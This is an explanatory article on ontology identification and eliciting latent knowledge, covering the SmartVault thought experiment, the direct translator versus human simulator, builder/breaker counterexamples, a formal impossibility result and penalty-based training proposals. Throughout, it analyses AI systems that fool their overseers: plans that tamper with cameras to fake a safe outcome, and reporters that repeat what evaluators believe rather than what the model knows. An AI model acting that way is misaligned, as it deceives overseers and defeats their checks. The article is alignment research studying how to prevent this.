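# Ontology identification: whether a trained model's internal concepts have one correct translation into human concepts

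## What the question asks and where it came from

Ontology identification is the problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, of working out how a trained model's internal states correspond to human concepts. In this literature, an ontology is the set of variables in which a person or a model represents the world. A person's ontology includes rooms, thieves and diamonds, while a model's might consist of quantities that have no everyday name. The main question is whether a model's internal states determine one correct translation into human concepts, or whether several translations fit all the available data but disagree with one another in the cases that matter.

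The standard illustration of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The actuators can combine in complicated ways to stop thieves, but no person can operate them well, so a machine-learning system does. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose forecast video people would judge best.

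Some of these sequences are too intricate for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The forecast video would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so a person watching it would have no reason to object. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues think a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat those too, and they dislike the idea of an endless contest with one's own security system. They would rather get the answer from the predictor. They argue that to forecast the footage correctly after the tampering, the predictor must somewhere reflect the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. It is hard to find where, and in what form, the predictor reflects this.

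### From internal states to human concepts

A predictor of this kind would typically be a neural network, which turns its input into its output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are its internal activations, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance. Training uses gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the network to reduce its prediction error, and keeps whatever activations help reduce it.

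Some activations may represent latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers from sensor data but that no sensor measures directly. People constantly rely on such variables too. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, points out that trees, rocks and cars are all latent variables, since the eye receives only light. Even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

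To make the problem precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. Each node comes with probabilities for its value given the values of its parents, and the product of these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

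As a toy example of inference on such a net, suppose a thief comes one night in ten, always takes the diamond, and fakes the camera feed half the time. The screen then shows a diamond with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and when it does, the chance that the diamond is gone is 0.05/0.95, or about 5 per cent. A net with another node for the state of the camera's software could put that chance near 100 per cent on a night when someone has altered the software, even though the screen looks the same.

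Christiano and colleagues grant that a real network would do something much messier. They use the Bayes net as a test case because they doubt that the mess would make the problem easier.

The person also has a Bayes net, but with different nodes. In the report's simple example, the predictor has one node for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The person has a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A mapping is a function from the predictor's internal state to the value of a human concept. In this example the mapping is easy to write down. It goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of the person's options covers those coordinates, and returns that option. A reporter is a component that learns to answer human questions from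 the predictor's internal state. Ideally it would compute this mapping, but it could also answer easy questions correctly by working out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The example is easy because "diamond" is already one of the values the predictor's nodes can take. If the nodes distinguished only kinds of atom, the mapping would need a definition of diamond in terms of atoms. If they described quantum fields, it would first need a definition of an atom. The earliest work on the subject started from such difficulties.

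### Early work: goals in a changing ontology

The first account that Christiano and colleagues know of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc considered an agent whose goal is expressed as a utility function, which scores each state in the agent's ontology. Suppose the goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and the agent models the world with classical physics, in which temperature comes from the motion of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum description with no atoms among its basic elements, the utility function has nothing to apply to. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

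De Blanc tried to solve this by translating the new ontology into the old one. Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and U the utility function on O₀. Given a map φ from O₁ to O₀, one can score a state of the new ontology by translating it into the old one and applying U to the result. The map may be probabilistic, and it should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. To choose φ, de Blanc added a map in the opposite direction and looked for the pair of maps that makes each model the best substitute for the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the outcome back should give a result as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The same must hold in reverse, and the two models' predictions of sensor readings should match.

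In De Blanc's worked example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. It can step left or right, and its sensors register only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent's model gives the corridor four cells, but the corridor turns out to have five. De Blanc searched for a mapping between the two versions by hill climbing, which improves a guess step by step. Ten runs from random starting points found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves. In the best of them, each end of the new corridor maps to the matching end of the old one, the new second cell maps to the old second, and the new fourth maps to the old third. The new middle cell splits almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the old second and third cells. The right end still maps to the right end, so the agent's goal is preserved.

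De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large ontologies. Christiano and colleagues later pointed out a worse defect. A thief might tamper with the sensors so that everything looks normal, and a translation that maps this state to the normal one reproduces the old model's behaviour exactly. The criterion therefore favours the very translation one wants to avoid, so a good structural match doesn't guarantee a correct translation.

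In *Diamond maximizer*, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) posed a harder version as an open problem. The task is to describe a program that, with vast computing power, would create about as much diamond as physics allows. Yudkowsky deliberately chose a goal that is simple to define. The program should maximize the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. Human values are complicated, so a failure to specify them could have many causes. If the diamond task is still hard, the complexity of human values cannot be the whole explanation.

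Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers what happens to the goal of making diamond when an agent's understanding of physics changes. Suppose that engineers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build an agent that can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. Its model represents carbon as an object of type 6, and its utility function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others of the same type. Then experiments reveal nuclear and quantum effects. Nothing in the design makes the agent take the commonsense step of redefining carbon as a nucleus with six protons, which is called utility rebinding. Instead, the simplest hypothesis it can consider is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount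 of diamond in that imagined outer universe, and we can't predict what this would do to the real one.

Even a successful rebinding involves a choice. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon-12, but two more neutrons. A goal defined before neutrons were discovered does not determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, which can stay open even after all the facts about chimpanzee brains are known.

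LessWrong's *ontology identification*, a tutorial on the problem, separates two difficulties in the diamond case. The first is that the territory may be unknown, since physics could yet revise what protons and quarks are. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, similarly argues that a theory of learning should not take present-day physics for granted, because reality looked Newtonian to scientists in past centuries. The second difficulty is that the map may be unknown. A programmer might know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find its representation in the agent's model, especially if the agent keeps reorganizing that model to save computation. On Arbital, this difficulty was expected to arise long before any machine discovered new physics.

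A commenter on the Arbital article objects that the whole difficulty arises from the toy example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the agent's model by hand, which would not work for any realistic goal. A system that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could presumably relearn it in the same way under a new physics. This seems right as a criticism of hand-written goals, but we would still need to know what the system has actually learned to refer to. The later work starts roughly from that question.

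### The 2021 formulation

Wentworth's essay falls between the two periods. He leaves out the scientific revolution and poses the problem for any two models: which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model? Human values mostly concern latent variables. For example, people want others to be happy, and a video of smiling faces would not satisfy that want.

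Christiano and colleagues then narrowed the term to the case where the learned model does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. This case is part of the wider problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which also includes predictors that learn or pursue goals while making a forecast. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

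Christiano and colleagues regard their departure from earlier usage as mostly a matter of framing, but it changes what counts as success. De Blanc and Yudkowsky were concerned with a goal that has to survive a change in the agent's ontology over time. In the 2021 version, the predictor can stay exactly as training left it, and the problem is to translate between the model's ontology and a person's. This version also sets aside most edge cases. For example, if a thief replaces a diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms, one by one over many years, there is no required answer to whether the diamond is still there. A reporter does have to answer "no" when the diamond has plainly gone and the predictor's computation reflects that. Christiano and colleagues also assume less about the inside of the predictor, which might not look much like a world model.

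An ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's variables do not correspond simply to the person's. The report describes three kinds. One is a lower-level mismatch, in which the predictor works with finer parts than people do, such as atoms where people think of solid bodies and fluids. The mapping must then combine many small variables into one large one. This kind is closest to the diamond maximizer. Christiano and colleagues find it useful to imagine but unlikely to occur, and they suspect that the right mapping would be comparatively easy to identify if it did.

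A mismatch can also arise when the predictor models the world at a higher level than people do and skips the variables they care about. It might forecast the course of a society from regularities in how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or prefers. One could still derive forecasts of what individuals will say, but their actual preferences would be harder to recover because the model may have no variable that represents them.

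Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches, which fit neither description. The predictor might work by rules of thumb entangled with particular beliefs, or by a mass of useful correlations with no hierarchy. They had little evidence for this. In the large language models of 2021, they could point to some structures that people recognized and many that people did not. They allowed that this could mean either an alien ontology or a familiar one that nobody had yet decoded.

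### Existence, identifiability and training

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argued that the name "ontology identification problem" covers a range of different problems that people had treated as one. Even the narrower problem of 2021 combines three questions: whether a correct mapping exists, whether the data rule out every other mapping, and whether training would find the correct one. To separate these questions, let z be the predictor's internal state and y the true answer to a question such as whether the diamond is in the room. The data are pairs (z, y) from cases that people can judge, and a mapping f fits the data if f(z) = y for every pair.

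The SmartVault example makes the existence of a correct f seem more obvious than it is. Christiano and colleagues admit in a note that they cannot say precisely what the mapping should do, or even why one should expect it to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor forecasts well because its variables correspond to something real, and human concepts work for the same reason, so a mapping could go from the predictor to reality and from reality to the person. Either step can fail. A human concept may correspond to nothing in the world, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The predictor may also lack variables to translate. An example from a discussion under *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a reply to the 2021 report, is a giant lookup table with a stored forecast for every input. Such a table would not fit in the universe, but it would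 forecast perfectly with no intermediate computation. Inferring from accurate forecasts that a predictor has an internal variable for the diamond therefore requires some assumption about how the predictor works.

Even if a correct mapping exists, the data may not single it out. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data fix it uniquely under stated assumptions, perhaps up to harmless changes such as relabelling. The mapping would be identifiable here if all the mappings that satisfy the assumptions and fit the pairs also agreed on every other state z that could arise, including states no person can judge. This depends heavily on the assumptions, because without any, there are always functions that match a finite set of pairs but differ elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues expect many reporters to do well in training, and some of those to behave badly on cases unlike the training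 data.

Gradient descent returns only one mapping, even when several fit the data. Which one it returns depends on factors such as the network's architecture, the starting point and any penalty that favours some solutions over others. Training might therefore reach the correct mapping reliably even when other mappings also fit. It might also miss a mapping that is the only one to fit the data, much as a hill-climbing search can get stuck at a poor translation of a five-cell corridor. For the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find.

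## Thought experiment: two reporters that give the same answers in training

Christiano and colleagues' doubt about gradient descent comes from considering the most obvious way to train a reporter. They picture the predictor as two stages, where the first infers what is happening in the vault and the second turns the result into a forecast video. The reporter is a second output attached to the first stage, so it can use everything computed there. It takes a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and training adjusts it until its answers match the ones people give.

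People can answer reliably only in cases they understand, so during training a weak AI operates the vault. A person can follow its plans from the video and the list of actions. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone watching would notice. Training on these cases is meant to produce a reporter that still answers honestly when a stronger system carries out plans nobody can follow. This seems plausible at first, because the predictor has to develop an understanding of the situation anyway, and the most natural way to answer might be to put that understanding into words.

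### How each reporter arrives at an answer

The person who labels a case also has to infer what happened from the whole video and the actions. They work out likely values for the nodes of their own Bayes net and answer the question using the relevant nodes. As before, let z be the predictor's internal state. Let o(z) be the part of z that represents the observations (the video and the actions), and let h(o) be the answer a person gives after seeing o.

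For each human concept, the direct translator applies a mapping of the kind described earlier to the predictor's nodes. The human simulator takes only o(z) from the predictor and then repeats the person's reasoning, so its answer is h(o(z)). It needs a model of how people reason. It could learn one itself or reuse the predictor's, since a predictor that forecasts videos with people in them must already model people to some extent.

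Christiano and colleagues write out both reporters for a world that runs on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells are dead. The predictor has learned these rules. It assigns a probability P(w) to every possible history w of the grid, given the evidence so far. The inhabitants see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They explain these counts by positing objects, such as a thing of size 5 that drifts diagonally, which is really a particular pattern of five live cells. If someone asks how likely it is that such an object is at a given place and time, the two reporters compute:

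Direct translator: the sum over all w of P(w) × (1 if w has the five-cell pattern there, 0 if not)

Human simulator: the sum over all w of P(w) × (the probability a person would give to the object being there, having seen only the counts in w)

Both sums use the same histories and the same weights. The direct translator looks up a fact about the cells in w, while the human simulator computes a person's opinion about w.

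Suppose, as in the earlier toy example, that someone has altered the vault camera's software and only the predictor's net has a node for this change. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

The human simulator can't avoid this error by reasoning better about the same video. Suppose the diamond is safe in one world, and in another a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera so that the observations o(z) are the same in both. Then the simulator's answer h(o(z)) is also the same in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

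### Identical loss

Training scores a reporter f by its average error over N labelled cases:

L(f) = (1/N) × [ℓ(f(z₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(z_N), y_N)]

Here ℓ measures how far an answer is from the label. The labels are human answers, so yᵢ = h(o(zᵢ)) for every i, and the human simulator matches them by construction. If the labellers are always right, the direct translator matches the labels too. The two losses are then equal for any ℓ and N.

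Suppose there are 1,000 labelled cases. The diamond stays in 700 of them and visibly disappears in the other 300. Both reporters answer all 1,000 correctly. Holding out 200 of these cases as a test would not distinguish the reporters, because both would answer those correctly too. Now a stronger system proposes 100 new plans. In 60 the diamond stays, in 20 the video shows it being stolen, and in 20 a perfectly faked video hides the theft. The direct translator answers all 100 correctly, while the human simulator answers 80 correctly and gets the 20 hidden thefts wrong.

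An accuracy of 80 per cent makes the human simulator look better than it is, because all its mistakes are thefts that it fails to report. If the system discards every plan for which the reporter answers that the diamond will be gone, the direct translator leaves 60 plans, all of them safe, while the human simulator leaves 80, 20 of them thefts. The system then picks whichever remaining plan looks best, which could be a theft, since a faked outcome can be made to look arbitrarily good.

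Suppose the labels are no longer perfect, because five thefts among the 1,000 training cases fooled the labeller, who marked the diamond as safe. The human simulator reproduces these mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator gives the true answers and scores 995. Training now favours the human simulator, which Christiano and colleagues describe as "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". Yudkowsky had seen this as the central obstacle.

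They nevertheless set labelling errors aside, partly because they see several ways to reduce them. Training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better. A second AI could point out how a labeller might be mistaken, and developers could recheck the few cases that influence the reporter unusually strongly. If 10,000 cases were enough to train the reporter, an error rate far below one in 10,000 would probably leave no errors at all. The more important reason is that even perfect labels would only make the two reporters tie. If something else broke the tie in favour of the direct translator, it would presumably outweigh a small number of errors too.

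### Attempts to break the tie with better data

The two reporters tie because every label is a judgement made from the video and the actions. An obvious remedy is to get labels from somebody who knows more. Christiano and colleagues first consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the case. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and plans around number 9. An observer looking for tampering thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that there was no tampering. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

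However, a bad reporter could simulate a more careful observer who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities and so finds number 9. Perfect inference would take too much computation in general, so the counterexample uses a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, though it would still miss some tampering. But if the predictor correctly forecast a normal-looking video, it presumably identified the vulnerability, and a reporter with similar computing power could too. Where the predictor missed the tampering, the direct translator would also be wrong. The direct translator therefore has no advantage on the training data. The two reporters give different answers later, when the strong system exploits something missing from the human net, such as a property of transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

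This suggests enlarging the human net. AI assistants could help people run experiments, weigh hypotheses and learn new concepts, and the operator could then use what they learned to label cases. Proposals for building such assistants safely include debate and iterated amplification, which break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work as well as anyone could hope.

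The problem is then the amount of computation required. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more than training the predictor alone, because otherwise somebody would have an incentive to skip it. Gradient descent found the predictor's net, while people and their assistants extend the human net by steps they understand, and there's no particular reason why the two processes should acquire the same knowledge for the same effort. A future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The bad reporter now does its best inference in the best model that people could reach within the limit on computation, so it fails when the vault's system uses knowledge beyond that model. Christiano and colleagues offer this only as a plausible case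 and allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

The last proposal, a speculative method called imitative generalization, uses the efficiency of gradient descent to improve the human net. It learns how well a person with AI assistants would forecast the video after each possible change to the net, and searches for the change that gives the best forecasts. A person then adopts the resulting net and uses it to operate the vault and label cases. Ideally, the search would add what people didn't know about transistors and leave the nodes for "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

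In the worst case, though, the net with the best forecasts has no such nodes, or has nodes with the same names that stand for different things. A person who adopted it could forecast the video extremely well without knowing whether the diamond was in the room. This ontology mismatch is why the argument needs ontology identification.

Christiano's earlier essay *My research methodology* gives a reason why the search might produce such a model. Suppose the best model describes atoms, and a simple rule reads the video data off them. Adding a statement of which atoms make up the diamond would not improve the forecasts, and it would make the model seem less probable in advance. The search balances these two factors, so it would tend to select a model without the statement.

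People could still study the net itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to living in a simulation and receiving its source code from the aliens who run it. Discovering the simulation's rules by experiment might take tens of thousands of years. With the code, people might match its parts to familiar objects much sooner, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. But the researchers want a procedure that would recognize the right match for any net, and they don't have one. Without it, people have an excellent predictor and some labelled cases, and their search for a mapping might return a human simulator.

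The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announces a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), explains why two other sources of evidence could fail. Waiting to label a case until the truth comes out might not work, because a thorough attacker could disconnect the camera and actuators from the real building and attach them to a convincing simulation. No later action would then reveal the truth. Examples of visible tampering might not teach a reporter about hidden tampering, because the two might have nothing in common that a person could recognize. The organizers suspected that better data alone could not solve the problem, and that the loss would have to depend on the model's internal structure.

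The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups about 90 per cent of them into families and describes a counterexample to each family. Most proposals penalised the reporter or changed what it can read from the predictor. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still pursues the idea of improving the supervision. It varies the quality of oversight during training in the hope that the model will extrapolate to an ideal evaluator.

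### What a worst-case counterexample can show

These exchanges follow a procedure that Christiano and colleagues describe as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case in which it might fail, such as one where the predictor and the person use different Bayes nets. The builder then says what the reporter ought to do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can object that the case is incoherent or that training would not produce this reporter. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose something new.

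The breaker may use improbable cases but not arbitrary ones. For example, a reporter that answers every question correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" would fit the same training data, but Christiano and colleagues exclude it because they expect ordinary regularization, which discourages contrived solutions, to deal with it. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it is a single, coherent way of answering questions and it models the process that produced the labels.

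The bad answer must also be a clear failure, meaning that the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know", but they look for cases where the model correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event happened. Many questions about translation don't meet this standard. For example, if people believed that miasma causes flu and the predictor represented viruses, a question about miasma might have no definite answer, so an odd answer would not count against a training strategy.

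Working out the details of a case can also show that it is impossible. *My research methodology* reports that this happened to the story about atoms. A computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that contains the computer itself, so no predictor could rely entirely on such a simulation. Christiano then replaced the atomic model with one simpler than atomic physics but still alien to people, and the difficulty returned.

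A counterexample that survives this treatment shows that a training strategy isn't guaranteed to succeed, but not how often it would fail in practice. Real networks are messier than these test cases, but Christiano gives two reasons for studying simple cases anyway. Capable networks will probably take some steps that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian updating, and a method that fails on simple reasoning seems unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning. A large, messy model is more likely to have some parts that are easy to read, but less likely to be easy to read throughout. Studying simple cases is a reasonable research strategy, but it rests on intuition. Training might favour direct translation in real networks because of some feature that a Bayes net doesn't capture.

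*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, warns against reading the breaker's cases as predictions. It makes the general point that feedback consistent with the behaviour one wants to teach is also consistent with an exact model of the process that gives the feedback. Feedback alone therefore can't rule out that a trained model has learned to model that process, though this may never happen.

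One commenter on the essay objects that the method leads researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they consider only contorted solutions. For example, suppose an agent first learns by imitation and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. If its early updates attach to a concept of diamonds instead of a concept of its training process, the feared outcome may never develop, and researchers can investigate whether this happens. The essay's author replies that a builder is free to make this argument. The rules do allow it, but the commenter has a point about how people use them. The counterexamples show only that a method could fail, and people can easily come to assume that it will.

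### A formal version

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the informal argument into theorems. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. A decision node represents an agent's choice, and the arrows into it show what the agent can observe when choosing. A utility node represents the reward that the agent is trained to maximize.

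In the simplest example, an AI answers questions about the weather. Measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind have arrows into the decision node D, which is the AI's answer. The variable Y, whether the sun was shining, influences the measurements, but nobody recorded it, so it has no arrow into D. Y also has no arrow into the utility node U, because developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe.

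A distributional shift replaces some of the diagram's probabilities, for example when the AI starts to receive reports from a hotter country. An agent is a rule that assigns a policy (a way of choosing answers) to each shift. It is robustly capable if the policy it assigns to each shift earns the highest possible expected reward under that shift.

The definitions of truth and honesty need two diagrams. M* describes how the world really works, and Mᴬ describes the agent's beliefs about it. An answer D = y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the most probable value of Y according to the agent's own model and observations:

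Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′, with probabilities taken from Mᴬ

A football referee who trusts linesmen whose calls are 99 per cent accurate will occasionally repeat a mistaken offside call. That decision is honest, because the referee believes it, but not truthful, because the call is wrong.

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which this gap closes. The agent's observations must determine the value of Y with probability 1 in the true model. The best policy must depend on how the world is, and the agent's answers must not affect the reward by changing the world. Then, in almost all environments, there is a level of capability above which an agent's best guess about Y is always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

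The proof starts from an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. The agent's regret is the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy. If its regret is at most δ under every shift, the theorem implies that every conditional probability in Mᴬ is within a constant multiple of δ of its true value. The probability of Y given the observations is calculated from these by addition, multiplication and division, so its error is also at most Cδ for some constant C. The true value y* has probability 1 in the true model, so the agent gives it at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is below one half, the agent gives y* a higher probability than any alternative, and its honest answer is the true one. For example, if C is 10 and δ is 0.03, the agent gives y* a probability of at least 0.7.

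This suggests that developers could make a capable model honest by rewarding true answers, but someone has to decide which answers are true. Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator E, whose best guess about Y determines the reward, so that U = 1 if D = E and U = 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator believes. It generalizes the human simulator to evaluators that need not be people.

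By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. An evaluator who errs at random in one case in a hundred makes no learnable mistakes, because the best guess about the verdict is still the truth. The labeller's mistakes about the five thefts would be learnable if the predictor could tell that thefts of that kind fool people. In such a case the evaluator's answer earns the highest reward, so an optimal policy gives that answer, even though a robustly capable agent has an accurate model and believes something else. This conclusion is stronger than that of the informal argument, which was only that errors favour the human simulator.

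Theorem 5.2 covers perfect labels. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training distributions S but makes some under at least one shift outside S. Suppose also that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S. Then the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares a goal that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The two answers coincide throughout S, so both goals have the same optimal policies there. An agent that pursues agreement with the evaluator under every shift, including those outside S, is therefore also optimal for the goal of truth on S, and an indifferent strategy may return it. Under the shift where the evaluator errs, this agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of the true one. In the vault example, S corresponds to the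 1,000 labelled cases. On the 100 new cases, the agent would average 0.8 when scored on truth, and the direct translator would average 1.

The theorem also helps explain why the three attempts at better data failed in similar ways. Each gave the vault a better evaluator or added harder cases to S. The same conclusion follows if at least one possible situation outside S would still fool the improved evaluator and nothing else selects between the agents. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. The labels may all be right, but they don't determine what the model will do with code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

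The assumption of indifference already contains much of the result. In the formal definition, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The word "may" in Theorem 5.2 therefore doesn't imply any particular probability. If we learned that gradient descent reliably finds the direct translator among reporters with equal loss, the theorem would no longer apply to it. The paper's abstract states the conclusion more broadly, as a limit on every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. But the proof doesn't cover a strategy that depends only on behaviour and has a known tendency towards one kind of solution. It does establish that good performance in training isn't enough on its own to select one reporter over the other.

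The other main limit bears directly on translation, because Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside. They assume that M* and Mᴬ contain the same variables, and that each question refers to one of these variables in a language that developers and agent share. The two-reporter problem evidently doesn't depend on a mismatch, because it arises even when the AI has a variable for exactly what people are asking about. But the definition of honesty requires the agent to have a most probable value for Y, so it no longer applies when there is a mismatch. The paper leaves open what an honest answer would be when Y corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

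## Penalties meant to select the right reporter, and why a larger predictor weakens them

When two reporters give the same answers throughout training, developers can still choose between them by looking at how each one computes its answers. The usual tool is a regularizer, a penalty added to the training loss that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Training then minimizes

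J(f) = L(f) + λR(f)

where L(f) is the average error on the labelled cases, R(f) is the penalty and λ is its weight. If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same L, so the one with the smaller R has the smaller J, however small λ is. Christiano and colleagues considered five candidates for R. For each one they found a situation in which a bad reporter could get the lower penalty.

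### Complexity, and the argument from size

The most obvious penalty is on complexity, measured for example by the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. It is meant to favor a direct translator, which needs only a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's variables, over a human simulator, which needs a whole model of how people think, including every concept, the relations among concepts and a procedure for inference. Developers could widen this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question. A translator that only locates diamonds needs very few definitions, while a simulator for the same task still needs most of the human model. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could then train a general reporter to agree with it.

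The simulator's complexity depends on the human model, which stays the same whatever the predictor looks like. But the translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's variables, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on how complicated that connection could become. A reporter that counts the people in a room, for example, needs a longer definition of a person as the predictor's variables go from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields.

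Some made-up numbers show the effect. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to specify and the translator takes 10 bits for each of the predictor's N variables:

Simulator: 1,000,000 bits

Translator: 10 × N bits

With 20,000 variables, the translator takes 200,000 bits, so the penalty favours it. With 100,000 variables, the translator and the simulator take the same number of bits, and above that the simulator takes fewer. With 1,000,000 variables, the translator takes ten times as many bits as the simulator. The labels, the training cases and the human model are the same throughout.

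The crossing point depends heavily on the assumed rate of growth. If only one variable in a hundred matters for a narrow question, the penalties become equal at 10,000,000 variables instead. If one rule can cover many similar variables, so that the translator grows by only 10,000 bits each time the predictor doubles in size, adding 1,000,000 bits would take about 100 doublings, more than any real predictor will go through. The argument works only if the translator's penalty grows roughly in proportion to the predictor's size.

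An appendix to the report shows how this could happen in the Game of Life, whose inhabitants describe each object by a few properties. One type, for example, has size 13, moves orthogonally at speed 2, and sometimes emerges when other objects collide. The simulator needs only this description, but the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object. The pattern is short for 13 cells, but for 13 million it could take millions of bits, while the inhabitants' description would hardly change. Christiano and colleagues estimate that the translator's complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the simulator's grows more slowly. They reach the same conclusion about computing time, because the translator has to check every cell in the pattern.

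In this example, the rules of the Game of Life stay just as short however many cells an object has. The number of variables the predictor reasons about grows, but this is different from the number of parameters in a network. A network with more parameters might be easier to translate, if the extra capacity let it represent "diamond" as a single variable. The argument therefore doesn't show that every larger model is harder to translate.

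It also concerns only which mapping scores better under a penalty. In the made-up example, the same two mappings fit the data at 20,000 variables and at 1,000,000, and the increase in size only reverses which one scores better. Whether larger networks also allow more mappings is a separate question, which experiments on small networks address by counting them.

Christiano and colleagues concede that their physics example is unrealistic and that it couldn't be extended forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. This limits how complex the translator can get, but the limit may be far above the crossing point. They also suspect that other kinds of mismatch could require a complex translator, and that this might already be true of the neural networks of 2021, whose inner workings looked complicated.

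### Computation time and late variables

Another approach would penalize the reporter for the time it takes to answer. A human simulator has to do inference in the whole human net to answer even a simple question, while a direct translator can look up a result the predictor has already computed. A larger predictor seems to weaken this penalty too. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes and most answers require looking at a large share of them, the translator will be slow even if it does very little with each node.

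But here the translator has a new advantage, because it can reuse the results of inference the predictor has already done in its own net. The simulator has to start again from the video, and the time this takes isn't really fixed, because good inference can require an enormous amount of work. The translator's advantage might therefore grow as the predictor improves.

The penalty selects the simulator only if inference in the human net is fairly easy on the training cases. It would be hard if the camera showed an encrypted message, because working out the original text could take too much computation. But the predictor couldn't decrypt the message either, so this case gives the translator no advantage. To favor the translator, developers would need cases that are hard to work out from the video but that the predictor has already worked out. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such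 a dataset, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the previous ones.

Christiano and colleagues would also accept a partial success, in which the fastest reporter uses direct translation as one component, together with some shortcuts that occasionally give wrong answers. If developers could separate out the translation component, they could discard the shortcuts. Imitative generalization might make this possible by having people, with AI assistance, learn both the translation and the shortcuts in a form they can use. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that better penalties would lead to such a reporter, but put the probability below 50 per cent.

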